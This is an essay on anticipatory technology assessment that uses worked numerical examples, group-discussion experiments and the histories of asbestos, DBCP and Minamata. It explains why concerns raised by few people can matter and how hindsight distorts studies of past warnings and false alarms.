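# Anticipatory technology assessment and the long tail of impacts

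## What anticipatory technology assessment looks for

Technology assessment is the study of the effects a technology has or may have on a society, especially those that are unintended, indirect or take years to appear. Its anticipatory form looks for those effects before they happen, while engineers, companies and legislators can still change course. An impact is any effect of a technology on people, groups or institutions, good or bad. Almost everyone who thinks about a new technology for a minute will think of some of its impacts, but much of the difficulty lies in finding and evaluating the ones that hardly anyone thinks of.

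The usual definition of technology assessment comes from Joseph Coates, who led the US National Science Foundation's programme of such studies in the 1970s. His 1976 wording, given in the International Association for Impact Assessment's short history *Technology Assessment*, describes policy studies that systematically examine how society may be affected when a technology is introduced, spreads or changes, with an emphasis on "unintended, indirect, or delayed" consequences. Porter (1995), in *Technology Assessment*, points out that economic analyses traditionally leave these effects out. Engineers and hospitals also use the phrase more narrowly, for the technical evaluation of equipment. Porter's 1993 search for it in a database of US government research reports returned 11,500 hits, and perhaps 15 percent of the small sample he inspected dealt with effects on society.

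Porter reprints an example that Coates devised in 1971 to show what "indirect" can mean. People buy television sets and have entertainment at home. They go out less to clubs and bars, so neighbours meet less often and know each other less well. They then find it hard to unite over common problems, and many feel isolated. Family members come to depend on one another for most of their psychological needs, and some couples who cannot meet those needs divorce. In this chain, divorce is the sixth-order consequence of television. Coates drew up similar chains for the automobile and the refrigerator, which also end in divorce, and Porter calls all three "semi-serious". In the Futures Wheel, a workshop method that uses the same reasoning, participants repeatedly ask what would follow from a change and write down the first-, second- and third-order consequences.

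A chain like this is a poor forecast. If each of the five later steps had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a one in six chance of happening. Technology assessors have mostly accepted this. According to IAIA, they wanted an early warning system to help policymakers and businesses see where to look, and never aimed to predict exact effects and dates.

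### The offices that do the work

The US Congress was the first legislature to set up an office for technology assessment. Its members felt that the executive branch had all the experts; Representative Chuck Mosher complained in 1972 that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". That October, Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act, which created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board, and committee chairs could request studies. By specifying "probable" impacts, the statute directed the office towards those its staff thought likely, which is a narrower brief than Coates's.

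The OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents over two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Many readers found them balanced and authoritative, but critics found them slow and costly, and some saw bias. Critics also said that the office had too few ways of hearing from the public and was inconsistent in spotting ethical and social implications, two complaints that bear directly on unusual impacts. The most influential charge in the debate over its closure was that it duplicated work done elsewhere, and Congress cut off its money in 1995. Congress never repealed the statute that created the office, so an appropriation could bring it back. The House voted $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final act included no money for it.

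By then European parliaments had taken up the idea. France has had an office since 1983, and Denmark had a government office from 1986 to 2011, followed by a non-profit with a similar name. According to Clarke (2025), in *Technological Impact Assessment*, the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network has 14 members and 11 associates. Most such offices report more or less directly to a parliament or a ministry, and none can make anyone act on the results. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, began doing assessments in 2002. It had finished 16 by 2019, when it opened a science and technology office with 49 analysts and plans to expand to 140.

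The institutions exist, but Clarke, whose article appeared in its journal version in June 2026, thinks they have lost interest in harm. He searched the Government Accountability Office's 60-page guidance on technology assessment and found the word "risk" once and "safeguards" not at all. For its study of the Internet of Things, which includes many consumer products, the agency consulted 27 experts in two meetings, and Clarke found no sign that it had engaged the public. He finds the European offices little better, since several treat citizens as an audience to inform and Poland's stated that it did not consult them. Word counts in a guidance document are weak evidence about practice, and the European offices' descriptions of themselves date from 2013. But Clarke also scanned the American agency's published reports and found only one case of consultation with public interest organisations,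 which an executive order required. These procedures offer few opportunities to identify impacts that only people outside the group of experts would think of.

### The Collingridge dilemma and anticipatory governance

Early warning matters partly because problems are harder to fix if societies wait for them to appear. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in 1980, and Genus and Stirling (2018) quote his argument in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people can control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This happens because people and institutions adapt to the technology and, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it in a restatement of the dilemma, constituencies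 with an interest in keeping it grow up around it.

Anticipatory work responds to the dilemma mainly by trying to learn more at the beginning. Another response is to keep the technology easy to change later. Genus and Stirling argue that Collingridge's modern admirers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, many of which are of this second kind, such as keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and choosing systems that tolerate error. These remedies work even against harms that nobody has thought of, unlike a list of foreseen impacts. But flexibility costs money, and imagining particular harms helps people decide where to spend it.

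Anticipatory governance is the attempt to steer a technology early by imagining several plausible futures, involving the public and feeding the results back into decisions. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defines it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". When he wrote this, he belonged to a nanotechnology programme at Arizona State University that tried to put the idea into practice. Guston insists that anticipating is different from predicting. He traces the word to the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, and he wants to emphasise capacity, in the sense of being ready.

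The capacity has three main parts:

- Foresight produces several plausible futures for people to deliberate about, in place of one predicted future to pursue.
- Engagement connects researchers with the general public, and information is supposed to travel in both directions.
- Integration brings social scientists and humanities scholars into close work with natural scientists and engineers, often inside the laboratory.

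Guston adds that the parts fail if organisers run them separately. Public discussions need scenarios to consider, and people collaborating in the laboratory need those discussions to learn what the public values. He also wants the possible responses to include licences, liability rules, standards and codes of conduct, as well as going ahead with a technology or banning it. In practice, organisers have often built only one part. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) lists self-driving cars, solar geoengineering and carbon sequestration as cases where organisers engaged the public once and created no wider system to use the results.

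### Three kinds of scenario

Foresight mostly works through scenarios, which are short accounts of plausible futures. Definitions of the term vary. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) sort scenarios by the question the user wants answered. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", explorative scenarios "What can happen?", and normative scenarios "How can a specific target be reached?" They admit that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who were among the first to develop scenarios, would not have counted predictive ones as scenarios.

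Some electricity meters send each household's consumption to the supplier every half hour. A predictive scenario would estimate how many homes will have one in ten years and how many of the meters will fail. An explorative scenario might describe a tenant whose landlord sees her readings and works out that she has taken in a lodger. A normative scenario would start from a target, such as a tenth less demand on winter evenings, and work back to the steps needed to reach it.

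Anticipatory work favours explorative scenarios because they exclude fewer possible impacts. A forecaster looks for the likeliest course of events, so improbable impacts drop out at the start, and someone planning towards a target will mostly notice what helps or hinders it. An explorative scenario only has to be plausible. *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (2020) accordingly does not try to attach mathematical probabilities to outcomes, and *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of AI in the news, recommends scenarios as especially suitable for identifying novel issues. However, plausibility is a loose test, and somebody has to estimate afterwards how likely the events in an explorative scenario are.

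*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, mentions surveys, workshops and Delphi studies among the ways researchers produce scenarios. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and see each other's replies between rounds. In scenario writing, organisers ask each participant for a story with a setting, characters and a plot that leads to an impact. Scenario writing is a form of participatory foresight when the participants are not professional experts in the technology. A horizon scan, which needs no plot, is a structured search for little-known issues that could become important.

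### What a count of concerns measures

A more familiar way to learn what people expect from a technology is frequency-driven consultation, which means asking many people and ranking the answers by how many people gave or supported each one. A bar chart of the results typically has a few tall bars on the left and many very short ones on the right. The short bars are the long tail of impacts, each named by only a few participants. A summary that lists the top ten concerns leaves out these impacts.

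Whether that is a loss depends on what the tail contains. The number of people who mention an impact doesn't measure how likely or severe it is, or how many people it would affect. In an invented example, a town of 50,000 households is about to install the half-hourly meters, and the council asks 200 residents what worries them.

| Concern | Residents who mention it (of 200) | Chance that it happens within ten years | Harm to each household hit | Households hit if it happens |
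|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bills in the first months | 90 | 95% | Slight: an hour on the telephone | 5,000 |
| Burglars use the readings to find empty homes | 60 | 2% | Serious | 20 |
| The supplier sells the data to advertisers | 35 | 60% | Slight | 50,000 |
| A violent former partner who still holds the account sees when someone is at home | 2 | 90% | Grave | 15 |
| A faulty update cuts off the whole town in winter | 1 | 1% | Grave | 50,000 |
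| The display glows in the hall at night | 1 | 99% | Trivial | 2,000 |

The two concerns at the top of the council's ranking are a nuisance and a remote possibility. The chance of the burglaries multiplied by the number of homes they would hit gives an expected toll of less than half a household (0.02 × 20 = 0.4). For the former partner, the expected toll is between 13 and 14 households and the harm is graver, though only two residents thought of it. For the power cut it is 500 households, which averages a 99% chance that nobody loses power and a 1% chance that everybody does. A harm like this, which spreads across a society or a market rather than stopping at single users, is a systemic risk.

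The bottom three rows have almost the same count but describe different kinds of impact. One is nearly certain and terrible for a few people, one is improbable but terrible for everyone, and one, a glowing display, is trivial. So a low count doesn't show that an impact is important either, and the tail includes many trivial impacts.

Whether an impact is "likely" also depends on whether the question is about the whole town or a single household. Some former partner in the town will very probably misuse the meter, but the chance for any one household is roughly one in 3,700. Residents who answer by picturing their own home will rarely think of this misuse, which is one of several reasons why few people may raise a valid concern.

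Porter splits the core of an assessment into three steps: impact identification ("what might result?"), impact analysis ("how much is likely?") and impact evaluation ("so what?"). A consultation helps with identification, since every answer adds a candidate to the list. Its ranking is neither an analysis nor an evaluation, though it can look like either.

The ranking does measure what is on people's minds, which can decide a product's fate. IAIA recounts how the appliance maker Whirlpool brought out a household trash compactor in the 1970s without fully assessing its social and environmental implications. Public worry about waste disposal led to hostile press coverage and local bans, and Whirlpool withdrew the machine. A simple count of objections might have warned the company.

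Which impacts fall in the tail also depends on whom the organisers ask. The two residents who thought of a former partner make up one percent of the council's sample. If the organisers asked 200 people in women's shelters the same question, that concern might well be the most common.

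## Why a concern raised by few people can matter

Ranking concerns by how many people mention them can mislead, even if every respondent is honest and well informed. Suppose a country of one million people is about to adopt a new technology, and the government asks a random 1,000 of them what they fear from it. Four hundred name an impact that would do one unit of harm, which could be a day's lost wages, to each of 400,000 people. Ten name an equally likely impact that would do 100 units of harm to each of 10,000 people. The second impact would do 2.5 times as much harm in total, but it would rank far below the first.

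The common concern would cause 400,000 units of harm if it came true, and the rare one would cause 1,000,000. Expected harm is the total harm multiplied by its probability, and the two are equally likely, so the rare concern's expected harm is 2.5 times as large. The government's ranking still puts the common concern first, because it received 400 mentions and the rare one received 10.

In this example, the share of respondents who name each impact equals the share of the population it would affect, 40 percent for one impact and one percent for the other. Ranking the impacts by how many respondents name them still gives the wrong order, because the count doesn't measure how badly each person would suffer.

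The argument depends heavily on the estimates, though. The rare concern no longer outweighs the common one if the harm is less than 40 units per person, or if the impact is less than 40 percent as likely. A survey that collects only mentions provides neither figure, and the ten people who named the impact may have exaggerated it. Adding up units also counts 100 people who each lose a day's wages the same as one person who loses 100 days' wages and perhaps a home. Most people would probably think the lost home is worse, which strengthens the case for looking at concentrated harms.

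In a 2024 article on regulating AI, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that people, including lawmakers, systematically overlook rare events with large consequences. Conventional risk analysis makes this worse by encouraging policymakers to dismiss whatever seems improbable or hard to quantify. Kolt wants cost-benefit analyses of AI rules to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, so that a grave impact would count for more than a milder one with the same expected harm. But an impact that few people mention is not necessarily improbable, and the argument supports such a concern only once somebody has shown that its worst case is bad.

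### Harm that falls on a few people

Sometimes few people report a harm because few are exposed to it, as with the residents in the smart-meter example who had a violent former partner. Such people may know things that others cannot easily find out, such as how workers really use a machine or what a village lives on. Workers who handled asbestos were in this position.

Large dams are another example. American officials developed cost-benefit analysis in the 1930s to appraise them, but *Empowering Designs* (Stirling, Leach and colleagues, 2007) says that researchers did not properly document the social and environmental impacts of dams until the 1980s and 1990s. Analysts traditionally valued irrigated land above common land and struggled to price livelihoods that had never entered a market. Families that grazed animals on common land could have told them about these omissions.

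The argument from fairness is separate from this argument from knowledge, and it applies even when everybody already knows about the harm. Suppose planners have a complete and accurate list of the families whose homes a reservoir will flood. The planners have nothing left to learn from them about the damage, but the families can still object to losing their homes so that other people can have electricity. Their objection does not depend on their losing more in total than everyone else gains. As Stirling and colleagues point out, analyses of dams typically set the rights of the majority against those of a small minority "who are asked to sacrifice their interests".

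Fairness is a reason to give a minority a hearing, compensate them or look for a different design. It doesn't justify giving every minority a veto, because almost any decision, including a decision not to build, leaves somebody worse off. The argument that exposed people know more about a harm is also limited, because they can be wrong about its cause. For example, a worker with a cough knows the symptoms best but may be mistaken about which dust caused them.

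Organisers can deliberately seek out exposed people. In 2001, Indian and British organisations convened a citizens' jury in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose government planned a commercial farming sector with genetically modified crops as a key component. In a citizens' jury, a small panel questions expert witnesses and gives a verdict. The organisers chose the 19 jurors from marginalised groups because poorer farmers had no voice in the plan. Most were dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, or adivasis, who belong to indigenous groups, and the majority were women. After hearing the witnesses, who included a representative of the biotechnology company Monsanto, the jurors recommended rejecting the plan. They opposed contract farming, the displacement of rural people and machinery that would replace labour, as well as the modified crops.

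British and Indian officials condemned the exercise, and critics called it rigged. Stirling and colleagues, whose research group included people involved in the dispute, accept that the jury selection was biased but consider the bias legitimate, given whom the planners had excluded. This seems right if the purpose is to find concerns, but a jury chosen this way cannot show how many farmers in the state would agree with it.

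### What groups leave out of a discussion

Rare knowledge can also get lost after organisers have brought together the people who hold it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. The researchers wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two each had four good and four bad. The remaining facts were neutral. Anyone who weighed all the facts should have preferred A.

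When every student read everything, 83 percent of the 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, Stasser and Titus gave each student all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, with a different two for each student. Together the four students still knew all eight, and the instructions warned them that other members might have facts they lacked. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A. Psychologists now call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the group can find the best option only by combining what each member knows.

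Discussion did little to correct the students' first impressions. In the version where each student's facts favoured candidate B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61 percent before the discussion to 75 percent afterwards. Seven groups with divided information chose A, but each included at least two members who had preferred A beforehand.

Stasser and Titus attribute the result partly to members arguing for the candidate they already like. The rest arises because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. For example, if each member who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it, a fact that only one member knows comes up 30 percent of the time. A fact that all four know comes up unless all four fail to mention it, so its chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent.

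The finding has held up well. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, list seven replications. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. *Quality of group decisions by board members* summarises its result, which is that groups often fail to share what each member alone knows and tend to stick with the option that most members preferred beforehand. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had three-person groups work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what all members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their choice.

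A workshop on a new technology can fail in the same way. If organisers invite a nurse, an engineer and a tenant so that each can contribute something different, an unstructured discussion may well produce a list of what all three already thought. Stasser and Titus give the same warning about groups whose members represent special-interest populations. Structuring the discussion seems to help. In the experiment in *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people who listed and structured all the information about each option were more likely to detect the best and the worst one.

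These experiments differ from a real assessment in important ways, however. The experimenters gave participants only true facts and a fixed set of options, and knew which option those facts favoured. In a real assessment, information that only one member has may be false. Groups may also overlook less information when they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer, an idea that Stasser and Stewart tested with a murder mystery in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992). People discussing the effects of a technology that does not yet exist can't have that belief.

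A lone dissenter may be useful even when wrong. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth became less interested in whether minorities persuade people than in whether they make people think differently, and her *Minority Influence Theory* reviews research on this question. In one experiment, people who heard a majority view tended to adopt it exactly, while people who heard a minority view more often found solutions that the minority had not offered, and these tended to be correct. In another, participants heard either a majority or a minority call blue stimuli green, and then gave associations to the words "blue" and "green". Those who had heard the minority gave more associations, although the minority was plainly wrong about the colour.

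The evidence is mixed on whether making more associations leads to better decisions. In *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, Martin and Hewstone gave participants a problem with a solution and then a similar problem to solve themselves, and the result contradicted Nemeth's theory. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that people may react differently to a dissenting opinion when they read it alone than when they have to argue about it in a group.

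In one experiment, three-person groups chose among three options. Groups in which everyone disagreed found the best option half the time, while unanimous groups never did. But with only three options, one member of each divided group had to have started with the right answer, so disagreement itself may not have been what helped. In a later experiment, 135 three-person groups chose among four job applicants, so all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Each group could identify the best applicant only by pooling what its members knew. Groups that initially agreed on a wrong applicant hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better, even if every member was wrong to begin with, and better still if one member was right. Dissent helped mainly by making the discussion more intense.

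This is good evidence that disagreement improves discussions, but it comes from people who took part in person and had preferences of their own. A rare concern in the appendix of a survey report may have no such effect. Organisers also cannot rely on appointing a devil's advocate. In one comparison with real dissent, a devil's advocate mostly led people to bolster the view they already held, though in a separate hidden-profile experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion.

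### Opening up and closing down

Andy Stirling, who with Genus defended Collingridge's neglected remedies, examines what happens to people's views after organisers collect them. In his terms, an appraisal closes down a decision if it reduces the variety of views to a recommendation of one course of action, or very few. Stirling and colleagues call such advice "unitary and prescriptive". An appraisal opens up the decision if it reports which courses look best under which assumptions, and they call this advice "plural and conditional".

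In the illustrative country, the government would close down the question by publishing either its ranking by mentions or a ranking by expected harm as the answer. It would open up the question by reporting that the common concern comes first if the aim is to spare as many people as possible, and that the rare one comes first if the aim is to reduce total harm or protect those hit hardest. It would add that the order by total harm reverses if the rare impact harms each person by less than 40 units.

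Openness in this sense is different from breadth, which depends on how many kinds of people, knowledge and options go into an appraisal. A mass consultation that hears from thousands of people and publishes ten main concerns is broad but closed. The jury in Andhra Pradesh included people the planners had ignored, but the organisers asked it for a single verdict. Stirling and colleagues think the organisers should have set out the different strands of argument. Experts working alone can also open up a question, for instance by showing how their result changes with their assumptions. Stirling argues in *Opening up or closing down?* that the distinction matters equally for expert analysis and public participation, and that both neglect it.

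A concern raised by few people can matter because people often disagree about what counts as harm. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, observes that much of the controversy over genetically modified organisms is about which harms matter, rather than how likely an agreed harm is. Some people worry about human health, and others about ecosystems, indigenous food cultures or who controls the intellectual property. Stirling calls this ambiguity. He distinguishes it from uncertainty, where there is no firm basis for probabilities, and from ignorance, where the possible outcomes themselves may be unknown. Under ambiguity, a rare concern may introduce a kind of harm that the organisers had not considered, and counting more answers will not settle how much it matters. Under ignorance, a rare concern may be the only sign of an outcome missing from the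 official list.

Somebody eventually has to make a decision, and Stirling, in *Towards a more convivial politics of science*, accepts that this closure is "not intrinsically bad", since it is how governments get things done. He objects mainly to hidden pressure for it. He also notes that tobacco and fossil fuel companies emphasised spurious uncertainties once the evidence had turned against them. This is a bigger problem for his position than he allows. A company that wants delay can use a report full of alternative possibilities, and a minister can pick whichever conditional answer suits the policy already chosen. If organisers publish rare concerns without sorting them, they leave the sorting to whoever has the strongest interest in the result.

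### Errors, limited attention and what a count is worth

Rare answers include misunderstandings, fantasies and jokes as well as overlooked harms. Stirling reports that some scientists fear irrational anxieties will push public engagement towards anti-science results. The arguments for taking rare concerns seriously do not remove this worry. In the example of the illustrative country, the rare impact was simply assumed to be as likely as the common one, and a belief can be rare because most people know it is mistaken.

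The number of people who raise a concern is some evidence of its importance. If many people have the same opportunity to notice a problem and they answer independently, a real problem will usually attract more reports than an imaginary one. And if two impacts are equally likely and equally severe for each person, the one that affects more people is worse. But respondents often don't have the same opportunity, and their answers often aren't independent. Three hundred people who repeat one newspaper story provide little more evidence than the story does. If 10 people out of 1,000 report something that everyone would have seen, the silence of the other 990 is strong evidence against the report, but it is almost no evidence if only those 10 were in a position to see it.

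A committee has limited attention, so if it receives 300 rare concerns, it may consider none of them properly. Stasser and Titus found a hint of this problem in the groups where everyone read all 48 facts. After the discussion, these students remembered fewer of the winner's bad points than before, possibly because they had more information than they could handle. Stirling and colleagues accept that shortages of time and money can justify a narrower appraisal.

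How much attention a rare concern deserves depends on how much it costs to check. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that someone describes a way in which a technology could do 1,000,000 units of harm. Most such concerns are mistaken, and there is a 2 percent chance that this mechanism is real. If it is real, the harm has a 10 percent chance of happening, so the expected harm is 100,000 units. A safeguard that prevents all of the harm costs 20,000 units, and an investigation that reliably establishes whether the mechanism is real costs 200.

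| Response | Calculation | Expected cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the concern | 2% × 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Believe it and buy the safeguard at once | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Investigate, and buy the safeguard only if the mechanism is real | 200 + 2% × 20,000 | 600 |

Believing the concern straight away costs ten times as much as ignoring it. Investigating it costs the least, even though 49 out of 50 such investigations will find nothing. If the chance that the mechanism is real falls below 0.25 percent, an investigation costs more than it saves on average.

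Consultation organisers don't know these probabilities so exactly, and real investigations sometimes reach wrong conclusions. Organisers can still screen rare answers with little effort before investigating any, by asking whether each answer explains who would be harmed and how, and whether the respondent was in a position to know. An answer that passes deserves a proper check even if only one person gave it, because its rarity makes it more likely that nobody has checked it yet, though rarity is no evidence that it is true.

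## Early warnings about asbestos and other hazards

Organisers of a consultation may wait decades to learn whether a rare concern was justified, but past hazards allow a quicker test. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, collected histories of such hazards in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). It asked experts on each hazard to date the early warnings, trace how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs. A second volume (2013) added more cases and a study of alleged false alarms.

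### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* credits the earliest account of the danger to Lucy Deane, one of the first women factory inspectors in Britain. In 1898 she included asbestos work among four dusty occupations under observation that year. Doctors had attributed some workers' injured lungs and bronchial tubes to the job. The government's medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope, and Deane described the particles as sharp, jagged and "glass-like".

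Deane wrote that only reliable statistics comparing workers' deaths or health would convince people, and that she had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them for any one factory. Without such figures, a visitor to an unhealthy factory would see a few old workers who seemed to thrive there, but not the ones who had died. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Politicians and policymakers received the inspectors' annual reports, but Gee and Greenberg found that they ignored the warnings without trying to refute them.

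In 1899 Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The patient said that the other nine people in his first workroom had all died at around 30. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906. He admitted that he had only the man's word for the deaths, and added that factories now took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling the dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Nobody checked the patient's story, although that would have meant tracing only nine people. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles, and the authorities largely ignored him too.

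Murray's reassurance about cleaner factories recurred over the following decades. The diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so evidence of harm came from older, dustier conditions, and manufacturers could always say that factories had improved since.

British officials looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act further. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough evidence to refuse cover to asbestos workers. A government study of 363 British workers, published in 1930, found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 percent of those who had done the work for 20 years or more and in none of those who had done it for less than four. These rates were probably underestimates, since the investigators examined only current workers and missed anyone who had left because of ill health.

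In 1931, Britain introduced its first rules on asbestos dust, 33 years after Deane's warning. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although people who installed and used asbestos faced greater risks. The authorities had brought only two prosecutions under the rules by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-term workers at one factory had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa published 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and traced all but two to asbestos. Some of the victims had played on waste dumps as children. Britain adopted a complete ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report.

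Gee and Greenberg expected asbestos to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the 35 years or so after they wrote. They also cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, according to which a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared some 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Most experts already accepted by 1965 that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

Deane warned about damaged lungs, but most of the predicted deaths are from cancers that nobody seems to have connected with asbestos until the 1930s. Controlling the dust to prevent lung damage would also have reduced the cancers, so her incomplete warning would still have been useful. Her evidence justified dust controls and a survey of workers' deaths, but probably not a ban. Asbestos also protected buildings from fire, and a writer claimed in 1919 that it could have prevented 95 percent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre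 fires in the 1870s and 1880s.

### Workers and fishermen who noticed first

Dibromochloropropane (DBCP) is a pesticide that kills worms in the soil around pineapples, bananas and other crops. In 1977 several men at a Californian chemical plant confided over lunch that they were worried about not having children. Their union arranged sperm counts for seven of them, and all seven were sterile. Bingham and Monforton report in *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility* that government researchers then examined 13 production workers at the plant and found that nine had no sperm and four had very little. The concentration of DBCP in the plant's air was less than half the limit regulators had recommended. Eula Bingham, who then ran the US workplace safety agency, received the union's message in July, and the agency issued an emergency standard in September.

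The men had suspected something for much longer. According to a medical study of the plant in the National Academies' *Environmental Medicine* (1995), they had become increasingly aware over several years that few of them had recently fathered children. By 1958, toxicologists working for Shell and Dow, which made the pesticide DBCP, had already found that it damaged the testicles of rats. At the highest dose in the Shell experiments, every male rat became sterile. The toxicologists published their data in 1961, but the product's label never carried a warning about the danger. Like the students in the hidden-profile experiments, the scientists and the workers each had only some of the facts. Unlike the students, however, the scientists worked for companies with a commercial interest in the product.

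In the Japanese town of Minamata, fishermen noticed damage long before doctors did. The European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease* reports that fish could not live in the water from the outfall of the Chisso chemical factory, and barnacles did not grow on boats moored nearby. The company dismissed these facts as "not scientific", although the fishing cooperative kept detailed records. The cooperative's catch fell from an average of 459 tonnes a year in 1950–1953 to 96 tonnes in 1956. In 1952 the fishermen asked the regional government for help. An official inspected the factory and recommended an analysis of its waste water, but his superiors did not follow up. Around 1953, cats that ate the local fish began to stagger, convulse and die.

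A doctor reported the first human patients in May 1956. By November, university researchers had concluded that fish contaminated with a heavy metal were making people ill, and they suspected Chisso's factory was the source. The metal was mercury, and Chisso kept using the process that released it until 1968. By 2011 the government had recognised 2,273 patients, and tens of thousands of other people had similar symptoms.

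A survey of the whole town in the early 1950s might well have ranked the fishermen's complaint low. Chisso paid half of Minamata's local taxes and, in 1960, employed about a fifth of its workers. But the fishermen complained repeatedly to people who could have acted, and Deane and Murray also reported to the government. According to the preface to the 2001 volume, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. Better ways of collecting rare concerns would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

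### Judging warnings by hindsight

These histories have a serious weakness as evidence about rare warnings. Each starts with a hazard that is now well established and traces it back to the first person to mention it, so the warnings they include were almost certain to be right. The chapter on asbestos would read the same however many mistaken concerns British factory inspectors had raised in the 1890s. Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it was. In 1906, Murray's patient, who now seems like a crucial witness, was one sick man whose story nobody had verified.

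The cases show that a warning from one inspector or a few workers can be correct, and that ignoring it can lead to a great many deaths. This is a good reason not to discard concerns just because few people mention them. But the cases can't show what share of rare warnings are right. A committee with 300 rare concerns could not tell from *Late lessons* whether to expect three or 150 of them to be right.

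### The search for false alarms

The editors of the first volume invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautionary action that had proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as a regulatory false positive, meaning that a government had acted against a risk that did not exist.

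Hansen and Tickner accepted a case only if a regulator had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the activity did not pose that risk. They sorted the 88 cases into six categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
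| The jury is still out | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, if critics consider accidents but leave out radioactive waste |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
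| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people |

Besides saccharin, the false positives were a 1976 mass vaccination against swine flu, American regulators' reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with cases where governments failed to act, and that fear of them should not prevent precautionary action.

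Louis Anthony Cox is the main critic of this work. His *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) responds to an earlier version, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox thinks testing how often precaution proves unnecessary is an excellent idea, but he objects that the researchers called many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he says they treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria can make even a nonexistent risk count as real, which could explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

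The definition also makes false positives hard to find, because it requires strong evidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A false alarm about a chemical can therefore stay in the "jury is still out" category for decades. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently but are confident that genuine false positives are few.

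Even if Hansen and Tickner are right about regulation, their count of four false alarms is incomplete. The MMR scare began with a 1998 study of 12 children, in which parents or doctors recalled that signs of autism had appeared soon after vaccination. Large studies later found no link, and ten of the 1998 study's authors withdrew their support for its findings. In the meantime the warning did damage, because people believed it and vaccination rates in Britain fell. Hansen and Tickner leave the scare out because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine.

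The swine flu alarm, by contrast, was the majority view. After an outbreak among soldiers at one army base, President Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the entire American population. One member of an earlier expert committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the minutes show no real discussion of his idea. The epidemic never came, and his advice turned out to be better. About 40 million people had the injection, which appeared to raise the risk of a rare neurological disease, and by mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

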